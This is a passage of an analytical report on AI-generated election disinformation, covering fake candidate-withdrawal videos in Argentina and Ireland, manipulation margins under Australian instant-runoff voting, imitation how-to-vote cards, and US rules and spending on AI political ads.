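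Politicians' own accounts are weak evidence of the video's effect. Macri called it an attempt at electoral fraud. La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso* reports that PRO told reporters on election day that the operation had failed because the truth was more powerful, but the polls were still open, so nobody could have known whether it had failed. Milei's critics predicted that voters would punish him for the video. Adorni won, so any backlash was too small to defeat him, though he may have lost some votes to it and gained others from the deception.

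### More false withdrawals in October

The same kind of fake appeared again before Argentina's national legislative elections of 26 October 2025. *Quinto panorama anti desinformación de cara a las elecciones legislativas* (2025), by the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, describes a video in which Jorge Taiana, a candidate for national deputy in Buenos Aires province, appeared to withdraw. The fake was poorly made, and his teeth changed shape from one frame to the next.

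Macri was targeted again when somebody replaced the sound in one of his 2015 campaign advertisements so that he seemed to endorse Provincias Unidas, a rival political force. By then PRO was allied with La Libertad Avanza, as La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* notes, so this time the fake video could have taken votes from Milei's side.

Chequeado found that such videos circulated within hours of the vote, which left little time to correct them, but in its review it did not estimate how many people saw them or changed their votes. "It was a joke" is a weak defence, because other people can share a joke as if it were real. In one case in the review, a TikTok account posted a fake confession by the governor of Buenos Aires province as comedy and disclosed that it was AI, but other users passed it around as real. The same could happen to a joke about a candidate's withdrawal, and a voter may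 have only a few hours to find out that it is false.

### The fake RTÉ bulletin

Ireland voted for a new president, a largely ceremonial post, on Friday 24 October, two days before Argentina's national election. Catherine Connolly, an independent backed by several left-wing parties, faced Heather Humphreys of Fine Gael, one of the two governing centre-right parties. A third candidate, Jim Gavin of Fianna Fáil, the other governing party, had stopped campaigning on 5 October.

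On the Tuesday night before the vote, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted an imitation of a bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. An AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that Connolly had withdrawn, and a fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". An AI version of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and Humphreys would become president.

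This lie had a slight basis in law. ODIHR's *Ireland, Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* (2026), a report by the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, says that if only one candidate is nominated, Ireland declares that person elected without a vote. But nominations had closed a month earlier with three candidates. Alan Smeaton, a computing professor quoted in BBC's *'Disgraceful' deep-fake AI video condemned by presidential candidate*, thought the claimed cancellation should have made most people suspicious, because they knew Gavin had withdrawn and would still be on the ballot.

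Both fakes imitated a source that voters already trusted. Macri had particular authority with PRO's voters, while RTÉ's newsreaders were familiar to supporters of every candidate.

The fake Macri message was meant to get PRO supporters to vote for Adorni, but the fake Irish bulletin could have kept both Connolly's and Humphreys's supporters at home, because anyone who believed it had no reason to vote.

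### Thirty thousand views and a margin of 489,156

Reports of the audience size differ. The Irish Times reported that the withdrawal video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Facebook removed it after almost 12 hours. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000 Facebook views for that video, but the figure probably covers the account's whole series. The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 views for several videos, some of which had been online for days. In the earlier ones, fake RTÉ journalists claimed that more than half of all ballots had been spoilt.

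Connolly won with 914,143 first preferences, or 63.4 per cent of valid votes. Humphreys received 424,987, so the margin was 489,156. The fake targeted Connolly, so it did not change who won, but it is unclear how much larger her lead would have been without it.

The table gives two estimates. The first assumes that each view came from a different Connolly voter, who then stayed at home. The second assumes that viewers resembled the whole electorate, including the majority who didn't vote, and that every viewer who would have voted stayed at home.

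| | 30,000 views | 160,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Votes lost from Connolly's lead if every viewer was her voter | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| Votes lost from her lead if viewers resembled the electorate | about 4,100 | about 21,700 |
| The lead she actually won | 489,156 | 489,156 |

Even the second row is far too high an estimate of what happened. It would be accurate only if nobody watched twice, every viewer could vote in Ireland, and all of them believed the story until Friday night. The 160,000 column also includes views of videos that didn't mention a cancelled election.

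Anyone who kept believing that the candidate had withdrawn would have had to miss a great deal of contrary evidence. In a survey reported in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission, 77 per cent of people had heard about the election on television or radio, and 56 per cent had discussed it with friends and family. The commission also ran digital displays around the country that counted down to polling day.

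Polling shows no obvious loss either. In a poll published the week before the election, 38 per cent of people backed Connolly, 20 per cent Humphreys and 5 per cent Gavin. Among those who named one of the three, the shares were about 60, 32 and 8 per cent, close to the final result. But a poll is not precise enough to detect a loss of a few thousand votes, and Connolly may have gained some sympathy. That sympathy could have come from more people than watched the fake, because far more heard about it on the news.

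The electoral commission's survey comes closest to a direct check on whether the fake kept people from voting, but its list of reasons would miss a small effect. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) lists the five most common reasons 387 non-voters gave for not voting. Being away from home came first, at 24 per cent, and a false belief that the election was off isn't among the five. Nearly two million registered people didn't vote. Even if 30,000 of them had believed the fake, they would make up 1.5 per cent of non-voters, or about six people in the sample, which is too few to make the list.

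### What a ranked ballot does with a false withdrawal

Ireland elects its president by instant runoff, which Irish law calls the single transferable vote. This system gives a voter some protection against a false report that her favourite has withdrawn, but only if she still ranks that candidate first.

A Connolly supporter who is unsure about the bulletin doesn't have to find out whether it is true before voting. The supporter can write 1 beside Connolly and 2 beside their next choice. If Connolly is still running, the vote counts for her in full. If Connolly has stopped campaigning and comes last, officials transfer the vote to the second choice.

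Lospennato's supporters in Buenos Aires, however, could choose only one list. Those unsure whether hers had withdrawn had to risk either wasting their vote on it or abandoning it while it was still running.

The ranked ballot does much less for a voter who is certain that Connolly has withdrawn. She may leave Connolly out and rank Humphreys first, which takes a vote from Connolly and gives it to Humphreys, as switching would under plurality rules. Ranking Connolly second wouldn't help, because officials would count that preference only if they eliminated Humphreys, who was one of the two strongest candidates. No ballot design helps a voter who stays home because she thinks there is no election.

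Most Irish voters seem to know enough to use this protection. In the electoral commission's survey, 87 per cent correctly answered that each of their preferences can help to elect a candidate. The question didn't cover rumoured withdrawals, however, and a voter could understand transfers but still think it pointless to rank a candidate they believe has withdrawn.

### Gavin's real withdrawal

Gavin, a candidate in the same race, really did announce that he was withdrawing. The official in charge of the election then consulted the attorney general and concluded that nobody could withdraw once nominations were final. The law required all three names on the ballot. This was confusing enough that Down Syndrome Ireland, a charity, asked the electoral commission how to explain it to voters with intellectual disabilities.

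Gavin received 103,568 first-preference votes, 7.2 per cent of the valid vote, nineteen days after he stopped campaigning. Officials never counted his voters' second choices because Connolly won on the first count, with 192,793 votes more than the 721,350 she needed. Had she fallen short, Gavin would have been eliminated first, and those second choices would have been added to the other two candidates' totals.

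Nobody knows why so many people voted for him. Some may have missed the news, while others may have been supporting Fianna Fáil or protesting against the remaining candidates. His 5 per cent in the poll suggests that many had decided to vote for him before they saw the ballot. He still received a substantial vote after a real and heavily reported withdrawal, so Connolly is unlikely to have lost most of her supporters because of a fake one that she immediately denied.

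Gavin's name on the ballot also removed a safeguard. In Buenos Aires, voters who saw Lospennato's list at the polling place had good evidence that she was still running. Irish voters couldn't conclude the same from seeing Connolly's name on the ballot, because Gavin's was there too even though he had withdrawn.

The real withdrawal probably disrupted the election more than the fake one. Voters cast 213,738 invalid ballots, 12.9 per cent of the total, and ODIHR attributes this largely to Gavin's late exit, which left only two active candidates. Voters gave a broader set of reasons in the electoral commission's survey, which allowed more than one answer. Of those who said they had spoiled their ballots, 45 per cent disliked all the candidates, 27 per cent thought the selection process unfair and 17 per cent complained of too little choice. An organised campaign had also encouraged people to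 spoil their ballots. International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* links that campaign to misleading claims, some of them in AI-generated posts.

Even if all 213,738 invalid ballots had been valid votes for Humphreys, Connolly would still have won on the first count with 55 per cent.

### Silence periods and speed of removal

Argentina bans campaigning shortly before a vote, during a period known as the *veda*. The veda began about two days before the Buenos Aires election, according to El Cronista, and PRO's complaint accused whoever spread the video of breaking it. A silence period is meant to give voters time to think without new claims that nobody can answer. But an anonymous account can ignore the ban and post a fake on the last evening, when opponents who follow the rules are supposed to have stopped campaigning.

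Macri and Lospennato both replied publicly despite the ban. The judges based their order to remove the video mainly on their power to protect the integrity of the election and on the risk that a false withdrawal would mislead voters, rather than on the ban. They could presumably have issued the same order a week earlier.

Ireland has no general silence period. Broadcasters used to observe a 24-hour moratorium on election reporting, but for this election the media regulator replaced it with a duty of "additional care" over sudden or unverified information. This makes it easier for radio and television to correct a fake that appears on the eve of a vote. The duty doesn't apply to social media, where the RTÉ imitation appeared.

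Facebook removed the Irish video on Wednesday, leaving more than a day for corrections before voting began. In Buenos Aires, only a few hours separated the earliest possible deadline for X from the opening of the polls. Releasing a fake on the last night leaves less time for a denial, but also less time for the fake to reach people. The two cases don't provide enough data to tell whether an earlier or later release would change more votes.

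The head of the electoral commission, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But the video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours. Meta, which owns Facebook, took down the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted the company. If views had accumulated at a steady rate, a two-hour deadline like the Argentine one would have prevented about 25,000 of the 30,000 views. Real audiences grow in bursts, so the actual number prevented could have been much larger or smaller.

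The electoral commission couldn't order the video's removal and had to rely on voluntary cooperation. Parliament had passed a law giving the electoral commission powers over online disinformation, but the government hadn't brought that part of the law into force, partly because the European Commission doubted that it was compatible with EU rules. YouTube deleted the channel that carried the video, while X only labelled its copies as manipulated.

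Researchers at EDMO Ireland, a group that monitors disinformation, tested this voluntary system during the campaign by reporting posts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) gives the results. The platforms acted on 13 of 26 AI-generated items and 13 of 85 other items of election disinformation, but on all 49 illegal posts, which were mostly photographs of marked ballots. Meta responded in an average of eight hours and TikTok in six. X wasn't part of the scheme.

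Clear illegality may explain the difference, although a photograph of a ballot is also easier to recognise than a false claim. A later bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados (2025), would expressly ban using AI to impersonate people in order to deceive voters, and cites the fake Macri as a reason. Such a ban would give a court firmer grounds for an order, but the judges already had sufficient grounds in May. The hours were spent on the complaint, the ruling and the delivery of a notice to X.

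## Ranked ballots and voting instructions in Australia

In Australia, second and later choices can decide who governs, whereas in Ireland's 2025 presidential election Connolly won on first preferences alone. Australian voters elect the 150 members of the House of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament, by instant runoff in single-member districts. Voting is compulsory, and a ballot that fails to rank every candidate is invalid, according to *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024). Voters therefore have to rank even candidates they have never heard of, and an attacker can try to change any part of the ranking.

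### How the runner-up can win

Suppose 1,000 people vote in a district with three candidates.

| | First choices | After C's elimination |
|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 470 |
| B | 300 | 530 |
| C | 280 | – |

Nobody has a majority, so officials eliminate C and look at the next choice on each of C's 280 ballots. B is next on 230 of them and A on 50, so B wins by 530 to 470. Under plurality rules, A would have won with 420 votes.

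An attacker who wants A to win could target the second choices of C's supporters. B won the final count by 60 votes, so if 31 of the C supporters who put B second put A second instead, A wins by 501 to 499. A smaller attack could also work, because B finished only 20 votes ahead of C in the first round. If 11 of B's supporters put C first, C has 291 votes and B has 289, so officials eliminate B. If B's votes then split 160 to A and 129 to C, A wins by 580 to 420.

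Those 11 voters only have to prefer C to B, and their opinion of A can stay the same. An operation to elect A could therefore consist entirely of praise for C, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm.

The table compares several ways of electing A. All but the first work by getting B eliminated early, assuming that B's remaining votes split between A and C in about the same proportion as before.

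| Change to the ballots | Number needed |
|---|---|
| C's supporters put A second instead of B | 31 |
| B's supporters put A first | 21 |
| B's supporters cast invalid ballots | 21 |
| A's supporters put C first | 21 |
| B's supporters put C first | 11 |

Moving B's supporters to A takes nearly twice as many people as moving them to C, because each switch to C both lowers B's total and raises C's. The fourth row is the strangest, because A wins by losing 21 first choices.

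The example depends on B being a compromise candidate. Most of C's supporters prefer B to A, but B's own supporters are divided between A and C. If fewer than 80 of the 289 remaining B voters preferred A to C, the same 11 switches would elect C, which may be the outcome the attacker least wanted. An attacker who interferes with the order of elimination therefore needs to know a lot about voters' later preferences.

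### Exact margins in New South Wales

Researchers who study these counts distinguish between the last-round margin and the true margin. The last-round margin is half the gap between the final two candidates. The true margin is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to elect somebody else. The researchers count a tie as a win for the attacker, so in the example the last-round margin is 30 and the true margin is 10.

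*Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) includes a real case of this kind, from the Sydney seat of Balmain in the 2011 New South Wales state election. With three candidates left, the Liberals had 15,293 votes, the Greens 14,584 and Labor 13,809. Officials eliminated Labor, and the Greens beat the Liberals by 19,141 to 16,664. Reversing that last round would have taken 1,239 changed ballots. But the Greens had stayed ahead of Labor by only 775 votes, so a different winner would have required at most 388 changed ballots.

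In New South Wales state elections, unlike federal ones, voters may stop numbering candidates whenever they like. When Labor was eliminated in Balmain, 4,557 of its votes went to the Greens and 1,371 to the Liberals. The other 7,881, more than half, dropped out of the count because they ranked neither remaining candidate. An attacker could therefore help the Liberals by encouraging Labor voters to put a 1 beside Labor and number no one else, and those ballots would still be valid.

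Working out a true margin is hard because each possible order of elimination needs checking, and ten candidates can be eliminated in more than 3.6 million orders. Blom and colleagues' algorithm discards whole groups of orders once it is clear that none can beat the best answer found so far. It took less than two seconds on each of 25 American elections.

Balmain seems to be unusual. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) applied the method to all 93 seats in the 2015 New South Wales election and found only five in which the true margin was smaller than the last-round margin. In three of these the difference was trivial or modest. In Maitland the true margin was 4,012 votes rather than 5,446, and in Lismore it was 209 rather than 1,173. The last-round margin is therefore usually a good guide to how close a seat was, but it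 is occasionally far too high.

They also added up the ballot changes needed in the closest seats to find how many would have changed the government. The Liberal–National coalition won comfortably, with 54 seats to Labor's 34, but it would have lost its majority if 10,398 ballots in the right eight seats had been changed, about 0.2 per cent of the 4.56 million cast.

That number overstates what an influence operation could do. Blom and her colleagues designed the method for audits, so it assumes an adversary who picks which ballots to alter after seeing all of them. A propagandist has to work before the vote, relying on opinion polls, and people may ignore the message. If 2 in every 100 conversations changed a vote, as in the American chatbot experiment, the 209 changes in Lismore would take about 10,450 conversations, all with the right kind of voter.

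### Vote-splitting and strategic voting

Under plurality rules, someone who wants A to win can promote a minor candidate who resembles B and draws votes away from B. Ranked ballots weaken this tactic because those votes return to B when the minor candidate is eliminated. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) describes instant runoff as arguably the only rule used in large real-world elections that is "independent of clones". Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, and under such a rule, adding one can't take victory away from the group. If B and C had been perfect clones in the worked example, one of them would have beaten A by 580 to 420, whichever was eliminated first. Real candidates are seldom perfect clones, so the order of elimination can still matter.

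*Beware the fake parties in the Victorian elections* (Banks, 2026) reports that before Victoria's state election of 28 November 2026, the pro-Israel provocateur Avi Yemini registered a party called "Free Palestine" to attract left-wing voters and direct their preferences to right-wing parties. Where voters number the ballot themselves, such a plan works only on those who follow the party's suggested order. It also doesn't require AI, since it only involves registering a party under a misleading name.

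Voters can try to exploit the count too. In the worked example, A's supporters could get B eliminated by putting C first. If B's 300 votes then split 166 to A and 134 to C, A wins when between 21 and 85 of A's supporters do this. B still wins if fewer than 20 do, and C wins if more than 86 do. A poll with a margin of error of three points is too imprecise for them to plan this. A chatbot could do the arithmetic, but it would also need more precise vote totals.

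Theory supports the same conclusion. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, modelled groups of voters who jointly misreport their preferences to get a result they prefer. In his model, voters' rankings cluster to some degree around a common order. Under instant runoff, even slight clustering makes successful manipulation extremely unlikely in a large electorate, while plurality and two-round elections need more clustering for the same effect. The model may not fit a district with three hostile camps well. The result also concerns voters who know what they want and vote insincerely to get it, so it does not show that instant runoff protects voters who have been deceived.

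Ranked ballots might also discourage negative campaigning, since a candidate who insults a rival risks losing the second choices of that rival's supporters. The incentive applies only to someone who has to ask for those votes openly. If an anonymous account attacks candidate B in front of candidate C's supporters to help candidate A, A risks losing the second choices of B's supporters only if people connect the account to A.

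### How-to-vote cards and their imitations

Few voters have opinions about all the names on a long ballot, so Australian parties hand out how-to-vote cards, leaflets that suggest an order for ranking the candidates. One Nation's card for the 2026 Victorian election, registered with the Victorian Electoral Commission, ranks nine candidates in the suburban Melbourne seat of Point Cook, 12 in Tarneit and 13 in Prahran.

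How-to-vote cards have lost much of their influence. *Trends in Australian Political Opinion* (Cameron, McAllister and Pietsch 2025) reports results from the Australian Election Study, a survey of voters after each federal election. The share who said they followed a card when voting for the House fell from 56 per cent in 1996 to 31 per cent in 2025. A false card can still mislead almost a third of voters, and these voters are easy to reach because they walk past the people handing out cards.

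The Point's *Misleading advertising laws could stamp out fake how-to-vote cards* (2026) explains that imitation cards often aim to capture a voter's second preference, by making a party's supporters think it favours a candidate it doesn't. They usually don't try to change the first preference. The Point belongs to The Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for such laws. The article's main example is the Canberra seat of Bean in the 2025 federal election, where opponents accused Labor of handing out flyers disguised as Greens material. Labor beat the independent Jessie Price by about 700 votes, and 9,757 people had voted for the Greens.

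To decide the seat, the flyer would have had to move about 351 of those Greens voters, or 3.6 per cent, from Price to Labor. If 31 per cent of the Greens voters followed a card, it would have needed to sway roughly one card-follower in nine. This isn't absurd, but nobody has shown how many people took the flyer, how many mistook it for a genuine card, or how many would have put Labor ahead of Price anyway.

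In a similar dispute in Victoria in November 2026, Labor volunteers at early voting centres in Point Cook and Tarneit handed out cards that told people to put the Greens first and Labor second. The Greens' own cards there gave only a first preference and left the rest to the voter. According to The Queenslander's *‘Dirty tricks’* (2026), the Greens complained that Labor's cards loosely resembled theirs and were designed to mislead. Mathew Hilakari, the Labor member for Point Cook, replied that the cards were clearly from Labor, whose state secretary had authorised them, and that a Greens volunteer had offered to hand them out.

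The Victorian Electoral Commission declined to discuss the case and made no public finding against Labor in that report. It confirmed that cards at early voting centres don't need registration, although other legal requirements apply. The gap is large because almost two-thirds of Victorians were expected to vote early.

In a second Victorian case that went further, an independent candidate circulated a how-to-vote card with Greens branding that favoured the independent and the Liberals and put the real Greens candidate last. The Supreme Court granted the Greens an injunction against the card, a rare intervention according to The Point.

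Neither account mentions AI, and there is no sign that it was used. A designer can copy a logo in an afternoon without it. AI could produce separate cards for each seat and language more quickly, but someone would still have to hand them to voters outside polling places.

### Invalid ballots

A voter who numbers her ballot incorrectly may lose her vote. At the 2025 federal election, 919,512 House ballots were invalid, an average of about 6,100 per seat. The invalid rate was 5.6 per cent, up from 5.19 per cent in 2022. Across seats, it ranged from 2 to 17 per cent, according to the Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election*. It was highest in Werriwa, in western Sydney, where the Australian Electoral Commission's *Informal votes by division* (2025) records 18,274 invalid ballots and a rise in the rate of seven percentage points since the previous election.

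In April 2026 the Australian Electoral Commission published its *Informal Ballot Paper Review*, an analysis of the causes of invalid votes. Staff sorted about 244,000 invalid ballots from 25 seats, and had chosen most of those seats because they had many invalid ballots.

| What the ballot looked like | Share of reviewed ballots |
|---|---|
| Incorrect numbering or method | 37.0% |
| Blank | 25.2% |
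| First preference only | 16.9% |
| Numbered 1 to 6 only | 12.3% |
| Other | 8.6% |

The commission judged that about 73 per cent of these voters had meant to cast a valid vote, counting only those whose intention it could infer. The Tally Room's *AEC releases report into informal voting* questions that inference, because some people may refuse on principle to rank a candidate they detest, knowing that this makes their vote invalid. The marks on a ballot can't show whether a voter did this deliberately, made her own mistake or followed a false instruction.

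Some of the most common voting mistakes would be valid on a different ballot. Numbering six boxes is enough for the Senate, the federal upper house, and a single 1 is enough in a New South Wales state election. A false instruction to vote in one of these ways would be easy to believe, since many people have voted that way before without a problem.

Wrong instructions may have invalidated many ballots at Missabotti, a polling place in rural New South Wales. More than a quarter of House ballots there were invalid, and 64 per cent of those had only the numbers 1 to 6. Media reports suggested that temporary electoral staff had told some voters the wrong rule. Voters had good reason to trust the staff, who spoke to them moments before they voted, so a video on a phone would probably have much less effect.

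Even honest campaign material may lead to invalid votes. Before Victoria's 2022 election, the state commission rejected cards from three independents that showed a 1 beside the candidate and blanks beside everyone else, because it thought they could have this effect. A tribunal overturned the decision, according to The New Daily's *Teals’ Victorian vote cards allowed to be used* (2022). If Labor's disputed cards in 2026 showed a complete ranking, they may have been less likely to cause invalid votes than the Greens' genuine ones.

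Simpler ballot rules would give AI-driven influence campaigns less to exploit. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* proposes letting voters give several candidates the same rank, so that someone who knows only two of thirteen candidates wouldn't have to invent an order for the rest.

### What the law forbids

At the 2019 federal election, printed plastic signs in Chinese appeared at polling places in the Melbourne seats of Chisholm and Kooyong, in colours much like the electoral commission's. The signs, which were made without AI, said that the correct way to vote was to put a 1 beside the Liberal candidate. The Federal Court found that they broke the ban on material likely to mislead a voter about casting a vote, as Maley recounts in *Managing electoral disinformation*, a chapter in a 2026 book on the 2025 election. The court nevertheless let both results stand.

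The ban is section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act. In 1981 the High Court held that it covers claims that could mislead voters about how to carry out their decision, but not claims that influence the decision itself. The section therefore prohibits a false claim that ballots count only if they rank the Liberals first. It doesn't prohibit a false claim that the Labor candidate takes bribes, although the candidate could sue for defamation.

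The same distinction applies to deepfakes. In October 2026 members of a parliamentary committee asked the electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, what he could do about a fake video of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash or biting the head off a puppy. He had no power to contain either, according to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), but he could act if a deepfake of a senior politician gave false instructions for completing the ballot. Pope suggested a legal duty to label deepfakes, but warned that a complete ban might breach Australia's implied constitutional freedom of political communication.

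The law thus protects the last step, marking the ballot, better than it protects second choices. Section 351 partly fills the gap by forbidding unauthorised claims that candidates are associated with each other. On polling day, 3 May 2025, a Federal Court of Australia judge relied on it in *Scarr v Greene* (2025) to stop the display of a sign at polling places while the case was pending. The day before the 2022 election, Labor won an emergency order against allegedly fake Greens signs in the Melbourne seat of Higgins, as Fredenburgh (2022) reported in *Labor wins court order for removal of ‘fake’ Greens election signs*.

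Courts can evidently move fast, but an order made on polling day now comes too late to help most Australian voters. In both 2022 and 2025, most had cast their ballots before that day, according to The Australia Institute's *The rise of early voting in Australian elections*.

South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory go further and ban materially misleading political advertising. A federal bill to do the same lapsed before the 2025 election. It would have given a panel 24 hours to decide complaints from the final days of a campaign, a deadline Maley considers absurd even for simple cases. The Buenos Aires judges needed less than four hours to act on the fake Macri video, but they could check it against their own records.

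### The 2025 federal election

Before the 2025 election, politicians and officials worried that AI would flood the campaign with convincing fakes. Maley concludes that no false claim had a decisive or substantial effect on the overall result. A government taskforce identified no interference, foreign or otherwise, that compromised the running of the election. Neither conclusion is based on measuring how many votes false claims changed, and the taskforce's finding does not rule out failed attempts at interference.

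The Australian Electoral Commission's *Disinformation register* has nine entries for the election and attributes none of them to AI. The only video listed, which supposedly showed an official rubbing out votes, was real footage of an official filling in paperwork at a 2023 state election. A Facebook post about six million missing ballots was based on a misreading of an incomplete count. It appeared four days after the vote, so it could affect trust in the result but not how people voted.

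Two entries concern ranked ballots. One is the belief that parties control voters' preferences, which comes from old Senate rules that largely let them do so. A voter who believes this may see little point in ranking the candidates herself. The other is a supposed "vote of no confidence", which the commission found on TikTok five weeks before polling day. The claim was that a new election would be held if enough people left the ballot blank and wrote on it that no candidate suited them. Anyone who did this cast an invalid vote. The commission has corrected the same claim at several elections, but nobody knows how many invalid votes it has caused.

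The register is a poor guide to how much AI material circulated, because it leaves out claims about parties and candidates. Surveys don't measure this either, since they record what people believe they saw. *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly half of Australians thought false information about candidates and parties had spread online. Before the vote, 43.9 per cent expected generative AI to make elections less fair and 10.5 per cent expected it to make them fairer. People with these worries were less satisfied with democracy, though the survey can't show which came first. Confidence in the vote count remained high.

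Labor won 94 of the 150 seats, so it would have had to lose 19 of them to lose its majority. Some individual seats were far closer. The Liberals lost Bradfield, in Sydney, by 26 votes after a recount, and were expected to win Goldstein, in Melbourne, by fewer than 200. If 14 Bradfield voters who ranked the winner above the Liberal candidate had reversed that order, the Liberals would have won the seat. No survey or experiment could detect an effect that small, so the finding of no substantial effect on the election doesn't rule out a decisive effect in a single seat. The defeated Liberal candidate in Bradfield, Gisele Kapterian, announced a court challenge but said that "there is no question regarding the integrity of our electoral system".

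## AI advertising under American, Brazilian and Australian spending rules

In a seat as close as Bradfield, a campaign would pay a great deal for another 30 votes, but how much it may legally spend depends on the country. American law sets no overall limit on campaign spending. Brazilian law limits every campaign's spending and covers much of the cost from taxes. Australia has legislated caps, but has not yet held a general election under them. AI complicates such caps because it changes what a campaign can buy with the money it is allowed to spend.

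### Why American outside groups can spend without limit

The US Supreme Court treats spending on political speech as speech protected by the First Amendment. It allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent corruption or the appearance of it, and it defines corruption narrowly, as money exchanged for official action. A large gift to a candidate might buy such a favour, so the court allows limits on donations to candidates. It sees much less danger in money that a group spends without consulting the candidate. Candidates, parties, individuals and outside groups may therefore all spend unlimited sums independently, according to *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), a notice from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law.

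OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) traces the current system to *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that gave corporations the right to spend unlimited amounts on elections. Another ruling that year led to the super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend any amount as long as it doesn't coordinate its advertising with a candidate.

On 30 June 2026 the court went further and struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that limits remain on what individuals may give to a candidate or party. The court reasoned that those limits and the disclosure rules were enough to prevent corruption.

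The United States therefore has to rely on disclosure for much of what other countries do with caps. A super PAC must report its donors, and close to an election it must report large purchases within a day or two. The public learned from such disclosures in September that a group associated with President Trump was putting $10 million into ads for the Texas Senate race (Boak, 2026, *Trump's first major midterm money move*). But a super PAC's donor can be a non-profit that doesn't have to name its own donors. The federal filings also don't have to show whether an ad contains AI.

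In the Texas Senate race, a spending cap that applied only to candidates would hardly have affected the Republican side. Outside groups paid for $74 million of the $96 million spent on advertising in the race between 28 September and 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, spent $0.67 million himself.

Unlimited spending buys less advertising than the totals suggest. In the last 60 days before a general election, US federal law requires broadcasters to charge candidates their lowest rate, but this doesn't apply to outside groups such as super PACs. Scher (2026), in *The Republican Plan to Buy the Election Got Too Expensive*, argues that relying on super PACs therefore narrowed the Republicans' financial advantage. Over one two-week period, ad spending for Republican Senate candidates was 36 per cent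 higher than for Democrats ($267 million against $196 million), but it bought only 20 per cent more broadcast spots. Some of the money may have gone to other media, so these figures don't give an exact price per spot.

### American rules on AI in ads

No US federal law requires a label on an AI-generated political ad. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) decided against writing new rules and instead explained that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI as it covers any other technique (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, the decision didn't require any additional disclaimers.

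That ban is narrower than its name suggests. It mainly stops candidates and their staff from posing as a rival's campaign in a damaging way. The main part doesn't apply to super PACs. Even if it did, a super PAC that put its own name on an ad with a fake version of a candidate it opposes wouldn't be posing as that candidate's campaign.

States have done more, and 29 had election deepfake laws in effect by August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Maryland bans political deepfakes all year, and Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set period before an election. The other states require disclosure, but most do so only within 90 days of the vote, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. An advertiser can avoid those rules by running ads earlier. PolitiFact reports that the group Citizens for Sanity posted its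 AI ads mocking James Talarico, Paxton's opponent, about six months before the midterms.

The First Amendment limits these laws too. Courts have permanently blocked the ones in California and Hawaii. One of the California laws, which a federal judge struck down in August 2025, would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge in February 2026 because the state legislator who asked for an emergency order had waited 16 months to do so (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether the ban is constitutional.

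Broadcasters can't block every false ad. A station may refuse a super PAC's ad that it considers false, but federal law forbids it to censor an ad from a legally qualified candidate. Candidates therefore have more freedom than outside groups to put a deepfake on television, and they also pay less for the airtime.

### 220 ads and $137 million

The Wesleyan Media Project, which made the most careful count of AI advertising in the midterms, put spending on AI ads at $137 million by 11 October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project found 220 ads in 34 states, and that 27 per cent of the ads disclosed the use of AI. In the 2024 campaign, the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending.

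The $137 million is an estimate of all spending on ads identified as using AI, not just the spending on AI itself. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an earlier release, explains the method. The researchers looked for ads with AI disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff flag suspicious images. For each ad they identified, they used an estimate of total spending from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising. If a group spends $1 million on an ad in which AI generated one background shot, the whole $1 million goes into the total.

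The spending total combines very different uses of AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, observes that AI can replace stock footage of a handshake or make an opponent say things he never said. A Paxton ad did the latter, with a fake Talarico who wrote in a Bible with a crayon. But there is no obvious reason that an artificial handshake would make an ad more persuasive than a real one.

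The $137 million averages about $623,000 per ad. Steve Kramer's fake Biden recording cost $150, about 0.02 per cent of that average. A polished television ad costs more to make, since somebody has to write, edit and check it, but the comparison suggests that nearly all of the $137 million went to the companies that show ads to people.

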